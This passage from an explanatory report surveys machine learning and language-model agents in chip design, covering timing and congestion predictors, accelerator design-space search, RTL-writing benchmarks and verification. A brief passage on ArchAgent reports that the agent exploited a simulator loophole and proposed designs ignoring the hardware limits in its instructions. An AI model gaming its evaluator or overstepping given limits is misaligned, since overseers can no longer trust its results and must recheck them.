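| Average time to predict slack | 31 seconds | 47 seconds |
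| Average time for routing and timing analysis | 793 seconds | 1,097 seconds |

The average drop on unseen circuits is modest, but the two lowest scores on these circuits, 0.73 and 0.79, came from the two largest circuits the team added to an existing dataset. This is a bad sign for commercial blocks, which are much larger.

A model with an R² of 0.89 can also make errors large enough to matter, because R² measures error relative to the variation in arrival times, which is wide within a circuit. If arrival times have a standard deviation of 2 nanoseconds, an R² of 0.89 corresponds to a typical error of 2 × √0.11, or about 0.66 nanoseconds, and a path can easily miss its deadline by less than that.

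The team tested its formula for final slack with the true arrival times from the routed circuits, so it tested only the second half of the method. Even then, the estimates were too optimistic on 17 of the 18 circuits with late paths. On y_huff, the slowest path missed its deadline by 1.07 nanoseconds, but the method found no violation. On another circuit, it estimated a worst shortfall of 1.18 nanoseconds when the real one was 5.62. Errors in the predicted arrival times would add to these errors.

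An optimistic error like this lets a bad placement through to routing, so engineers discover the problem only after the step they had hoped to avoid. A pessimistic error makes them enlarge gates or move cells to fix paths that were fine, which increases area and power. A predictor can still help engineers choose which of many placements to route first, but they have to base the final decision on a routed layout and an ordinary timing analysis.

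### Predicting congestion

Routing fails when too many wires need to cross the same part of the chip. *HGRP* (2026) defines the congestion of a grid square as

max(demand − capacity, 0) / capacity

so a square with room for 50 wires and a demand for 60 has a congestion of 0.2.

The usual quick estimate of routing demand, called RUDY, spreads each net's wire evenly over the box around its pins. *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (2026) gives the density as (w + h) / (w × h) for a box of width w and height h. A net whose box is 60 by 40 micrometres adds 100 / 2,400, or about 0.042 micrometres of wire per square micrometre, so a grid square of 10 by 10 micrometres inside the box gets about 4.2 micrometres of wire. Adding up all the nets gives a map of demand. Because a real router places wire along specific paths and detours around full squares, the map can be wrong in crowded areas,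 where accuracy matters most.

In *VeriHGN*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a graph network to make a better map. The graph has separate nodes for cells, nets and grid squares, with links between cells and their nets, between nearby cells, and between neighbouring squares. Each block of four squares also has its own node, as do successively larger areas. A crowded square can thus affect the prediction for a distant one through a long net that crosses both.

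The network ranked cells by congestion better than earlier methods on all three benchmarks. Two come from CircuitNet, an open dataset for predicting congestion and violations of manufacturing rules. But accuracy fell clearly when Hu and colleagues applied the network to unfamiliar designs without retraining, and they do not consider it ready for practical use in that setting.

*AiEDA* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. The team divided 30 designs into 19 for training, three for tuning and eight for testing, so no test design appeared in training. An image network used maps of cell, pin and net density, along with the RUDY estimate, to predict an early global router's congestion map, which is itself an estimate of congestion in the finished wiring. On the test designs, the network tended to overestimate congestion but got the pattern right. A placer mainly uses congestion predictions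 to decide where to spread cells out, so a roughly uniform overestimate does little harm there, but it would matter more to an engineer deciding whether a block needs extra area.

If a predictor misses serious congestion, engineers may have to repeat placement or even rewrite the RTL, as *VeriLoC* (2025) notes. For a block with millions of cells, one pass through physical design can take days to weeks.

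### Small gains after later steps

The code-rewriting and ABC experiments stop well before the finished layout. The *Alpha-RTL* experiments synthesise circuits with Yosys but don't place them, and a stronger commercial tool might find some of the same savings by itself. The gains from the modified version of ABC were measured after gate sizing but before placement and routing.

Later design steps can remove a gain made in synthesis or turn it into a different kind of gain. *Post-Placement Buffering and Sizing Contest* (Kahng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 ISPD contest, which concerned one of these steps. Entrants received placed circuits with 15,000 to 1.4 million cells and could add buffers, resize gates, or swap gates for faster versions that leak more power. This step may enlarge gates that synthesis kept small to save area on a slow path. If synthesis has made a path faster,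 the step can use the spare time to fit slower gates that leak less, which turns the speed gain into a power saving.

The contest's main score, relative to OpenROAD's own sizing program, is

80 × TNS improvement + 40 × dynamic power saving + 40 × leakage saving

with penalties for electrical faults, congestion and long running times. Halving the total shortfall earns 40 points, and cutting dynamic power (the power used in switching) by 5% earns two. Four of the 12 circuits were hidden from the entrants, and the organisers scored timing and power after global routing. This is a fairer test than measuring a circuit straight after synthesis, although detailed routing can still change the result.

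A percentage improvement in slack can be much larger than the resulting gain in speed. The rewritten ABC improved worst negative slack by 8 to 9% on average. Suppose a circuit has a clock period of 1,000 picoseconds and its slowest path is 100 picoseconds late. An improvement of 8.5% cuts the shortfall to 91.5 picoseconds, so the circuit could run with a period of 1,091.5 picoseconds instead of 1,100, which is less than 1% faster.

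A gain this small could also be hidden by the variation between runs that the San Diego group found. Averaging over many circuits, as Yu and Ren did, makes it less likely that the gain after synthesis is due to chance. Researchers would need to complete several layouts of each circuit with each version of the tool to find out how much of the gain remains after layout.

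## Simulation studies of AI-chosen accelerator architectures

Placement, synthesis and routing all start from a structure that an architect has already chosen, and a poor choice can waste far more than a good layout saves. In *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators*, Zhang, Huda and colleagues (2021) found that EfficientNet-B7, an image-recognition network, used only 14.8% of the arithmetic capacity of Google's TPU-v3. A chip with the same peak speed but a better structure could in principle run the network almost seven times as fast. In design-space exploration, a program searches for such structures by proposing a design, scoring it with a simulator or a simpler cost model, and trying again.

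### What an accelerator architect chooses

Accelerators spend most of their time multiplying matrices, often on systolic arrays, which are grids of small multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours. The architect chooses the number and size of the arrays, the amount of on-chip memory, and the speed of the link to main memory. The number format also matters, because 8-bit numbers take up half as much memory as 16-bit ones but may make the network less accurate. Most of the searches below fix the format in advance.

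An accelerator also needs a mapping, which specifies how a neural network's loops run on the hardware. For a layer with 56 × 56 positions, 64 input channels and 64 output channels, one mapping uses a 64 × 64 array to handle all the channel pairs at once and processes the positions in blocks of 14. For each block, on-chip memory must hold 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights and 14 × 64 = 896 inputs, or about 5 kilobytes at one byte each. The chip processes 224 blocks to finish the layer.

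Many cost models start from a formula known as the roofline:

attainable speed = min(C, B × I)

C is the peak arithmetic speed, B is the memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches. TPU-v3 can perform 123 trillion operations and fetch 900 billion bytes a second, so it needs about 137 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. EfficientNet-B7 performs 63 operations per byte, which limits it to 57 trillion operations a second, or 46% of the peak. The rest of the loss comes largely from the shape of the arrays. The network relies on depthwise convolutions, which process each channel separately and can fill at most 9/128 of a 128 × 128 array. These convolutions account for 5% of the network's operations and 65% of its running time.

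### Why exhaustive search fails

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, a Microsoft study of GPU design, let eight features vary. There were 4 options for the number of links between chips, 14 for the number of cores, 4 for the units in each core, 6 for the array size, 6 for the vector width, 7 for each of two memory sizes, and 12 for the number of memory channels:

4 × 14 × 4 × 6 × 6 × 7 × 7 × 12 = 4,741,632 designs

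A detailed simulation of one design takes about six CPU-hours. Simulating a space of nearly five million designs would take 28 million CPU-hours for a single workload, or more than three years on 1,000 processors. The design space in the Google study was larger, with about 10^13 hardware designs and more than 10^2300 combinations of hardware design and mapping.

### Searching hardware and mapping together

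Google's system, FAST, divides the problem among three programs. A black-box optimiser, which works only from the scores of earlier attempts, proposes the hardware. A second program looks for a good mapping of each layer. The third uses integer programming, a method for optimising yes-or-no choices, to decide which data should stay on the chip between layers. It minimises the total of

T = max(T_min, T_max − Σ t·p)

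over all layers. T_max is a layer's time if all its data come from main memory, and T_min is its time if none do. For each block of data, p is 1 if the block stays on the chip and 0 if it doesn't, and t is the time saved by keeping it there. The chosen blocks have to fit in the on-chip memory. Each search ran 5,000 trials of ten minutes to two hours.

FAST's designs for a single network averaged 3.7 times TPU-v3's performance per watt of peak power. The baseline was a simulated TPU-v3 on the same newer manufacturing process, so the process doesn't explain the gain. But FAST's designs only run trained networks, while TPU-v3 can also train them across thousands of chips. Some of the improvement also comes from software. FAST's mappings and data placement made the existing TPU-v3 hardware 1.7 times faster in simulation, although some of these optimizations might require hardware changes.

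To see what mattered, the team took one FAST design and changed one feature at a time back to TPU-v3's version.

| Design | Performance per watt on EfficientNet-B7 (TPU-v3 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Full FAST design | 4.27 |
| 128 × 128 arrays instead of 32 × 32 | 2.69 |
| 16 MB of shared on-chip memory instead of 128 MB | 2.26 |
| No integer program to keep data on the chip | 1.91 |

This is the main argument for hardware-software co-design, which means choosing the chip and its software together. Without the integer program, extra memory draws power without giving any speedup, so a search over hardware alone would reject it. A search over software alone would be limited to 16 MB of memory.

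FAST leaves the neural network unchanged, but engineers can adapt that too. EfficientNet-X, for example, replaces some of the depthwise convolutions with ordinary ones, which need more arithmetic but run better on existing chips. Searching over the chip, mapping and network together can in principle do at least as well as any narrower search, since it includes all the same options. But the space is even larger, and every change to the network requires a check of its accuracy.

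### Learning from logged simulations

A search like FAST has to start again when the target network changes. Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (2021) by training a neural network on a log of old simulations. Their system PRIME learned from at most 8,000 working designs, chosen from the worst of a random sample, plus designs that had failed to compile or run.

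The difficulty is that an optimiser tends to find designs whose speed the network overestimates. PRIME therefore trains the network to minimise the average of

(f(x) − y)² − α·f(x⁻) − β·f(x′)

where f is the predicted running time and y is the simulated time of a logged design x. The design x⁻ is one that an optimiser picked because the current network rates it highly, and x′ is one that failed. The last two terms push up the predicted times of such designs, which steers the search away from them. The simulator then checks the 256 most promising candidates.

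Nine networks took, on average, 1.54 times as long to run on accelerators found by a conventional evolutionary search as on PRIME's. Two speech-recognition networks account for most of this difference, with ratios of 5.8 and 6.6, and the average over the other seven is only about 1.04. On one of the speech networks, the evolutionary search's best design took 865 milliseconds, while the log of poor designs already contained one that took 585. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the conventional searches got stuck early, so the large ratios are probably due more to a weak baseline than to the quality of PRIME's designs.

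For one image network, PRIME's search needed about 7% of the evolutionary method's simulation time, not counting the time spent creating the log. PRIME also roughly matched evolutionary search on image networks not in its training data.

### Gradient search through a cost model

*DOSA* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) wrote the cost model as equations whose derivatives show how to improve a design, as in an analytical placer. It starts with the mappings and works out the smallest hardware that can run them, whereas most earlier systems picked the hardware first and then searched for mappings to suit it. For the example layer above, the smallest hardware is a 64 × 64 array with about 5 kilobytes of memory for weights and inputs. With several layers, DOSA takes the largest requirement of any layer.

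DOSA adjusts the block sizes of all the layers in small steps to lower a score, the energy-delay product (EDP), which is the total energy multiplied by the total time. Block sizes have to divide the loops evenly, so the program rounds them to legal values every few hundred steps.

After about 10,000 evaluations, DOSA's EDP was 2.80 times better than random search's and 12.59 times better than that of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose new ones. Bayesian optimisation had led for the first 1,000 or so evaluations but ended up about 4.5 times worse than random search, which suggests that its settings suited a short search. *ArchGym* (2023), a framework for comparing search methods, calls this kind of problem the "hyperparameter lottery" because a method's ranking can depend on luck in choosing its settings.

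Hong and colleagues also tested DOSA on the RTL of Gemmini, an open-source accelerator. Using its equations alone, DOSA improved EDP by a factor of 1.48 over the hand-tuned default, and adding a neural network to correct the predicted times raised this to 1.82. But the optimised versions had two to almost three times as much on-chip memory as the default. EDP doesn't account for area, so a designer with a fixed chip area might gain less.

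### Language models as architects

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began using language models to propose designs. In *AgentDSE*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose coding agent a task description, a simulator and a file for notes, and compared it with DOSA on 24 representative layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. When one chip had to run all 24 layers, the agent's energy-delay product (EDP) was 1.15 times better than DOSA's, and each run cost about $12 in model use. When each layer had its own chip, the two methods were about equal.

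That lead is small compared with the uncertainty about DOSA. When the team reran DOSA, it beat the result they had estimated from the original paper by a factor of about 1.3, a larger gap than the agent's lead over the rerun. The claimed saving in simulations is also doubtful. The agent made about 444 simulator calls, against 72,869 for DOSA, but all except 168 of DOSA's calls were to build a dataset that supposedly trained its predictor. Hong and colleagues describe DOSA's main cost model as a set of equations that needs no such training.

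In an experiment on one layer, the team hid the names and physical meanings of the parameters, leaving only numbers. The agent still matched DOSA but needed 71 simulator calls instead of 29. Knowledge of hardware made the search faster, but the language model could optimise well without it.

In LUMINA, a language model reads the simulator's code to learn which features affect speed and area, then changes the current design to relieve whatever is slowing it. With a budget of 20 detailed simulations, which took about a week, it found six designs that beat Nvidia's A100 GPU on speed and area when running GPT-3, while conventional methods found none. One of the six had fewer cores but larger arrays, and it took 28% less time than the A100 to produce the first word while using 77% of the area. However, the A100 also has to handle many jobs that this test doesn't cover. When a simpler model replaced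 the detailed simulations, even a conventional search that behaved much like random sampling found 24 designs better than the A100 in 1,000 tries.

*Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses the roofline to decide which of a language model's proposals to simulate in full. Suppose an accelerator takes 100 milliseconds to process a prompt, and arithmetic limits its speed for 60 of them and memory for the other 40. Doubling the number of arrays should cut the time to 30 + 40 = 70 milliseconds, while doubling the memory bandwidth should cut it to 60 + 20 = 80. If the predicted time is longer than the best so far, the program skips the simulation. It found the best design or tied for it in 74% of prompt-processing tests and 87.5% of text-generation tests. It made about half as many simulator calls as its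 competitors, which included two language-model systems from 2025, LLM-DSE and ChatDSE.

Agents do much worse without a simulator. *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan et al., 2026) tested four agents on 20 design tasks, four of them on accelerators. With repeated feedback from a simulator, all four agents matched or beat the baseline designs on average. Without it, only GPT-5.5 beat the baseline, at 1.21 times its performance, while the other three reached 0.45 to 0.72 times. The agents' predictions of their own designs' performance had median errors of 81 to 99%, and most of the errors were overestimates. Stronger models have come out since, but these results suggest that much of the success in the other studies depends on simulator feedback.

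### Chips for models that keep changing

A chip tuned to today's networks may suit later ones poorly. EfficientNet's depthwise convolutions need eight to nine times less arithmetic than ordinary ones, but TPU-v3's large arrays were poorly suited to them. Language models are also changing quickly, as He and colleagues note, with new forms of attention and networks that use only some of their parts for each word.

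One remedy is to optimise for several networks at once. On a set of five, FAST's single shared design reached 2.4 times TPU-v3's performance per watt, compared with an average of 2.8 times for five separate designs. A loss of about 14% is fairly small in return for flexibility, but all five networks already existed, so the test doesn't show how well the shared design would run a new kind of network.

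The FAST team also estimated that a chip for a single network would pay for its development after 2,164 to 3,534 units, assuming three years of use. Large data centres buy far more than that, but a company that replaced the network after a year would lose much of the saving.

*Agentic AI for Heterogeneous System Design Across Chip, Scale-Up, and Scale-Out Domains* (2026) describes language-model agents that choose both the chip and the networks that link chips into larger systems. Choosing them together could produce better combinations, but even more hardware would then depend on the same guess about future workloads.

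### Cost-model errors and unbuilt chips

The cost models are reasonably accurate on existing hardware. FAST's simulator was within about 8% of measured TPU-v3 performance on average, and the Microsoft team's was within 10% of real chips. DOSA's equations were within 0.18% of an established cost model's estimates, which are not hardware measurements. The Berkeley-led team also compared the equations' predicted times with RTL simulation and found a rank correlation of 0.87. The RTL tests measured only time, and the energy figures still came from a model.

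Errors matter more in a search than in a single prediction, because the search tends to pick designs that the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good and the model's errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 8%. The best-looking design will seem about 26% better than it is. Similar designs share many of their errors, so the real effect is probably smaller. FAST's gains of two to four times are too large to explain this way, but a lead of 5 or 15% could easily disappear on a real chip.

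An agent can also exploit a mistake in the simulator. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to invent rules for which data a processor should discard from its cache. In two days it found a rule that beat the previous best by 5.3% on traces of Google's workloads. But it also exploited a loophole in the simulator, and some of its proposals ignored the hardware limits in its instructions, so people had to check the final candidates. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for this kind of research, lists low-fidelity simulation and the effort of checking AI-generated designs among the main obstacles.

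None of these studies measured a manufactured chip whose design was found by search. One likely reason is the work needed to make one. According to the FAST paper, five to ten engineers took 20 months to bring Simba, a research accelerator, from architecture to tape-out, whereas a search takes days or weeks.

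## Benchmarks of language models that write hardware code

After an architect settles on a structure, engineers must write it as RTL. Language models already write a lot of software, so researchers have tested whether they can write RTL too. RTL looks like software but describes a circuit, so a line that would be correct in a program can be wrong on a chip.

### How hardware code differs from software

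Take a short specification: after each clock tick, the output q must hold the value that the input d had at the previous tick. This Verilog module does it with two registers, a and q:

```verilog
module delay(input clk, input d, output reg q);
  reg a;
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    a <= d;
    q <= a;
  end
endmodule
```

A plausible wrong version has = in place of <=:

```verilog
module delay(input clk, input d, output reg q);
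  reg a;
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    a = d;
    q = a;
  end
endmodule
```

In the correct module, both assignments happen at the same moment. Register a takes the new input while q takes the value that a held before the tick, and swapping the two lines would change nothing. The = sign works as it does in most programming languages, one line after the other. So a takes the value of d, q immediately takes the new value of a, and the data reach q one tick early. If both registers start at 0, the outputs are:

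| Tick | d | q in the correct module | q in the wrong module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both versions compile, and the error may show up only when another block combines q with data from the wrong tick. A software company can fix a bug like this with an update, but a chip company usually can't change the circuit after manufacture. It has to find a workaround or pay for new masks and wait months for new chips.

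Language models also have less hardware code to learn from. RTL is a small fraction of the code on GitHub, and companies keep much of their design knowledge private (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*). Even the public code is repetitive or poor. For *ACE-RTL*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected about five million RTL files but kept only 157,000 after removing duplicates, machine-generated netlists, files of extreme length, code that didn't compile and anything too close to a benchmark problem.

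### Scoring by simulation

In most of these benchmarks, a model receives a specification and writes a module. A simulator then runs the module with a testbench, a program that feeds it inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference design. The model doesn't receive the testbench.

Models give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers collect several and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c of them pass, then

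pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections that contain only wrong answers. With 10 answers, 3 of them correct, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five and C(7, 5) = 21 ways to choose five wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. For k = 1 the formula gives c/n, here 30%. The benchmark's score is the average over all its problems.

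A high pass@5 is useful only if the engineer can identify a correct answer among the five, which requires a good testbench when the design is new. Pass@1 is therefore a better measure of how far an engineer can rely on a model's first answer.

### VerilogEval and RTLLM

*VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) uses 156 problems from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog. The problems range from simple logic to finite-state machines, circuits that step through a fixed set of states. Many of the website's exercises rely on diagrams, so people rewrote them as text. GPT-3.5 wrote a second set of prompts from the answers (*From English to ASIC*, 2024). *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024) uses only the human-written prompts, because the machine-written ones can contain more detail than an engineer would normally give.

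*RTLLM* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started with 30 somewhat larger designs and was later expanded to 50. The average solution has 48 lines, compared with 16 in VerilogEval.

In 2024, GPT-4o had the highest score on the second version of VerilogEval, with a pass@1 of 63%. In *CPU-Eval*, Iwata, Masuda and Ishihara (2026) measured 92.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at low reasoning effort. They attribute most of the remaining failures on the shortest problems to faulty prompts or tests. *EvolVE* (2026) also describes inaccurate prompts and illogical reference designs that caused correct answers to fail. VerilogEval scores are therefore close to the highest achievable, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

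### CVDP

Nvidia released a harder benchmark, Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP), in June 2025. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems from scratch, and 783 passed quality checks. These cover 13 categories, including writing, completing, modifying and debugging RTL, writing testbenches, and answering questions about code. In 617 of them, the prompt contains everything the model needs. The other 166 are for agents that can open files and run tools.

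When the benchmark was released, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest pass@1 on the single-prompt code-generation problems, at 34%. It scored 48% on writing RTL from a specification, but far lower on writing testbenches.

Pinckney and colleagues describe two typical failures. A model implemented a sorting algorithm that makes N passes over N items, but it updated the pass counter one tick late, so the circuit took N ticks longer than the specification allowed. Another model assigned the results of 4-bit operations directly to an 8-bit output, although the upper four bits should have been zero. For NOT, Verilog widens the input to eight bits and then inverts all eight, so 0101 becomes 11111010 instead of 00001010.

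Agents have since scored much higher. In Deng and colleagues' system, a specialised model writes the code, and Claude 4 Sonnet reads the simulator's error reports and suggests fixes. The system keeps a record of past attempts and starts over when it gets stuck. It solved 96% of the specification-to-RTL problems and between 81% and 91% in three other categories. In a later post, Nvidia reports an average of 97.1% over nine categories for the same agent with Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model.

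These scores are not comparable with the 34%. Under CVDP's rules, models and agents can't see the tests, but Deng and colleagues ran every attempt against the benchmark's own tests and gave the agent the expected and actual signals. They allowed up to 30 rounds in each of five parallel processes. In one problem, the specification didn't clearly state that a decoder had to realign its data, and the agent worked this out from the expected outputs. The results show that agents are good at repairing RTL when they already have a reliable test, which an engineer with a new design would first have to write.

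Single-attempt scores have hardly moved. Deng and colleagues measured 49.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 42.3% for GPT-5 on specification-to-RTL problems. Wizwand's *Verilog generation on CVDP cid03*, which collects published scores, lists 44% for GPT-5.5 and 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 as of May 2026. Test settings may differ, but a year of better models would probably have raised scores if the problems measured only skill. Incomplete specifications probably explain part of the stagnation, since a model has no way to infer a requirement that appears only in the hidden tests. Deng and colleagues give ambiguous specifications and mismatched tests as one of two main reasons for their agent's remaining failures.

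Si2, an industry group that has adopted the CVDP benchmark, describes a June 2026 version that adds 100 problems from over 40 open-source projects, including larger designs. In July, Si2 opened a public leaderboard that marks which results have been independently verified (Berke, 2026, *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard*).

### The harder tests of 2026

For *RTL-BenchLS*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 10,028 designs and scored answers with an equivalence checker instead of testbenches. In the first task, a model describes a design in words, within a set length, and then rebuilds it from that description. In the second, it reconstructs a part that the team has removed. The third uses 108 real bug reports from open-source projects. The best of eight models scored about 23%, 28% and 12% on the three tasks.

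Some of the difficulty comes from how the tasks are written and scored. A short description may leave out details that no model could recover, and a bug fix has to match the developers' own fix exactly, so a different but acceptable repair is marked wrong.

CPU-Eval's tasks are closer to an engineer's work. Iwata and colleagues took six open-source processors, most from families that companies or universities have manufactured, and split them into 339 parts. A language model writes one part, and the benchmark puts it into the complete processor, runs test programs and compares the results with those of a software simulator of the instruction set. In one example, the open model Gemma 4 31B wrote the arithmetic unit of ibex, the small processor core from OpenROAD's tutorial. The unit it wrote dropped the top bit of two numbers used in division, so the processor divided 2,007,723,920 by −279,519,456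 and got −6 instead of −7.

Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 62.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 47.5%, while the five open models scored between 19% and 25%. Scores were much lower on SystemVerilog parts of more than 500 lines, at 43.5% for Opus 5, 20.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 1.4% for the open models. Both commercial models ran at low reasoning effort, and stronger models have come out since, so the best current score is probably higher.

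The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released another benchmark in October 2026, and that the best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%. ChipAgents sells chip-design automation, so it has an interest in the results. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on chip design and ten other fields, and the best model scores 12% across all of them.

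| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at release | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval, second version | 156 small modules | 63% (2024) | 93% (2026) |
| CVDP, one attempt | 783 problems in all | 34% on code generation, 48% on specification-to-RTL (2025) | 50% on specification-to-RTL (2026) |
| CVDP, agent that can run the hidden tests | Nine code categories | – | 97% (2026) |
| RTL-BenchLS | 10,028 designs and 108 bug reports | 23%, 28% and 12% (June 2026) | – |
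| Nvidia and ChipAgents | Chip-design tasks for agents | 16.6% (October 2026) | – |
| CPU-Eval | 339 parts of six processors | 63% (November 2026) | – |

### Adapting models to hardware

Developers have three main ways to make a general model better at RTL. In domain pre-training, the model keeps learning to predict the next piece of text, but on hardware code and documents. *The Dawn of AI-Native EDA* (2024) names Nvidia's ChipNeMo as an early example, and notes that a company can adapt an open model without sending its designs to anyone else. Some developers also change how the model splits text. A general model may break a Verilog keyword such as posedge into several pieces, and Zang and colleagues explain that treating it as one piece lets a longer design fit into the model's context. They recommend letting the model look up factory files and in-house rules, which can change weekly, instead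 of retraining it.

Synthetic data make up for the shortage of public examples. Deng and colleagues used language models to turn their 157,000 files into 1.7 million exercises. In some exercises, a model wrote a specification for existing code. In others, it removed a feature or inserted a bug, and the original file served as the answer. Another model scored how well each specification matched its code, and the team discarded poor matches. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, on the remaining exercises took about 10,000 GPU-hours.

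The third method is reinforcement learning with feedback from a simulator. *Alpha-RTL* applied it to one design at a time. Iwata and colleagues cite VeriReason, which instead trained on a dataset of problems, with testbench results as the reward, and improved its score on VerilogEval.

To test their adapted model, Deng and colleagues used it instead of Claude 4 Sonnet to write the code in MAGE, an older agent.

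| CVDP category | Problems | Solved with Claude 4 Sonnet | Solved with the adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 94 | 44.7% | 46.8% |
| Specification to RTL | 78 | 53.9% | 55.1% |
| Code modification | 55 | 50.9% | 70.9% |
| Debugging | 35 | 60.0% | 62.9% |

The gain over Claude was 11 problems in code modification and one or two in each of the other three categories. Many of the training exercises involved adding a missing feature to existing code, which is close to what the modification problems require. The training clearly helped with that kind of task, but there is little sign of a broader gain.

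Older adapted models did much worse than Claude 4 Sonnet on specification-to-RTL problems. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 49.5%, while ScaleRTL, the best of the older adapted models, scored 29% and RTLCoder scored 3%. A small adapted model can still be useful if it is cheaper to run or has to stay inside the company, but general models have improved so quickly that this advantage may not last.

### Contamination

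A model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training. VerilogEval is especially exposed because its problems come from HDLBits, a public teaching site. CPU-Eval also uses public code, including BOOM and Rift2Core, two advanced processors written in Chisel, a less common hardware language. BOOM is more popular, with 2,238 GitHub stars to Rift2Core's 41. Opus 5 did better on BOOM than on Rift2Core for parts of similar length, whereas the open models did about equally well on both. Iwata and colleagues suggest that Opus 5 may have seen more of BOOM's code.

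Filters catch only close copies. Deng and colleagues removed training files whose Jaccard similarity to a benchmark problem was above 0.8. This measure divides the number of fragments that two files share by the number of distinct fragments across both. If each file has 100 distinct fragments and they share 80, the similarity is 80/120, or 0.67, and the file stays in the training set.

Writing new problems is safer. *NotSoTiny* (Kestor, 2025) describes a benchmark that regularly adds designs from Tiny Tapeout, a project that lets hobbyists and students have small chips made. HPAI-BSC's *LLMs for Chip Design* lists a July 2026 release with about 1,150 entries. Nvidia instead keeps CVDP's reference answers private. *GateTruth* (2026) notes that this makes the tests harder for outsiders to check, because an audit has to start from a correct design.

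### Weak and faulty tests

That audit method is mutation testing, which inserts faults into a correct design and checks whether the testbench detects them. The wrong delay module above shows why this is necessary. If a testbench holds d at each value for several ticks and checks q only at the end, both the wrong module and the correct one pass. Iwata and colleagues found a similar gap in their own tests. A faulty memory unit that wrote zero on every store passed at first, because the comparison recorded register changes but not memory writes.

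A test can also reject correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that six modules collected as buggy examples were functionally equivalent to the correct modules they were paired with. They had failed only because of simulator details, such as an explicit delay in the code. Equivalence checking avoids many of these problems, but it requires a correct reference design.

Even a perfect test of a small module leaves out much of the work of designing a chip. The longest solution in VerilogEval has 78 lines. The longest part in CPU-Eval has 3,176 lines, but the prompts list each part's connections and required behaviour, which Iwata and colleagues worked out from the finished processor. In a new design, someone has to decide the connections and behaviour first.

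### Correct code and good circuits

Most benchmarks give a correct circuit full marks even if it is slow or large. A 64-bit adder with 63 levels of delay passes the same functional test as one with six.

RTLLM, an early benchmark by Lu and colleagues, scores whether the code compiles, whether it works and how good the resulting design is. CVDP includes 41 problems on improving existing code, some of which set a target for area or delay. When the benchmark was released, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 44% of these problems, and a common failure was not reducing area enough. *CktEvo* (2026) tests whether models can optimise complete multi-file designs.

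Companies have begun to report using language models to improve their own chips. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom AI chip, and improved several open processor cores. The models were working on existing designs, so engineers had a baseline for measuring improvement, but most benchmark problems that start from a specification still test only whether the code works.

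## Tests of AI in hardware verification

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Most blocks are harder to test than an adder because their correct output also depends on earlier inputs, so a bug may appear only after a particular sequence of inputs. Engineers can simulate only a tiny sample of what a chip might do, and much of their work is choosing that sample and deciding when it is good enough.

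### How engineers verify a chip

Most testing is constrained-random simulation. Engineers write rules that define legal inputs, and the simulator generates random inputs that obey them. A checker compares the outputs with the expected ones. Functional coverage records which situations on an agreed list have occurred, such as a write to a full queue. Each entry on the list is called a bin.

Most of the difficulty comes from bins that random tests rarely hit. Suppose a bin requires one particular 16-bit address. A random test has a 1 in 65,536 chance of hitting it, and after 65,536 tests there is still a 37% chance that none has. Someone then has to write narrower rules for generating tests or write a test by hand.

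A filled bin shows that a situation occurred, but the chip may still have handled it wrongly. Engineers catch such errors with checkers and with assertions, which are statements that must hold at every tick. In SystemVerilog, `req |-> ##[1:5] gnt` means that a grant must follow every request within one to five ticks. A simulator reports any tick at which the assertion fails. A formal tool tries to prove that no legal sequence of inputs can violate the assertion, and produces a counterexample if it finds one that does. But the number of possible states doubles with every register bit, so the tool may run out of time on a large block. A proof also covers only the properties that engineers wrote down.

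### The Wilson Research Group survey

Wilson Research Group runs the field's main survey every two years for Siemens EDA, which sells verification software. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs. Verification took about half of project time, somewhat less than the 60 to 70% that other authors give. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, cite staffing figures from the 2024 round. An average project had over 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers at its peak, and the designers spent half their time on verification.

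First-silicon success means the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. The figures in the table are for custom chips, except the 2026 entry on schedules, which covers all participants.

| Round | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of earlier rounds | About 30% | About two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
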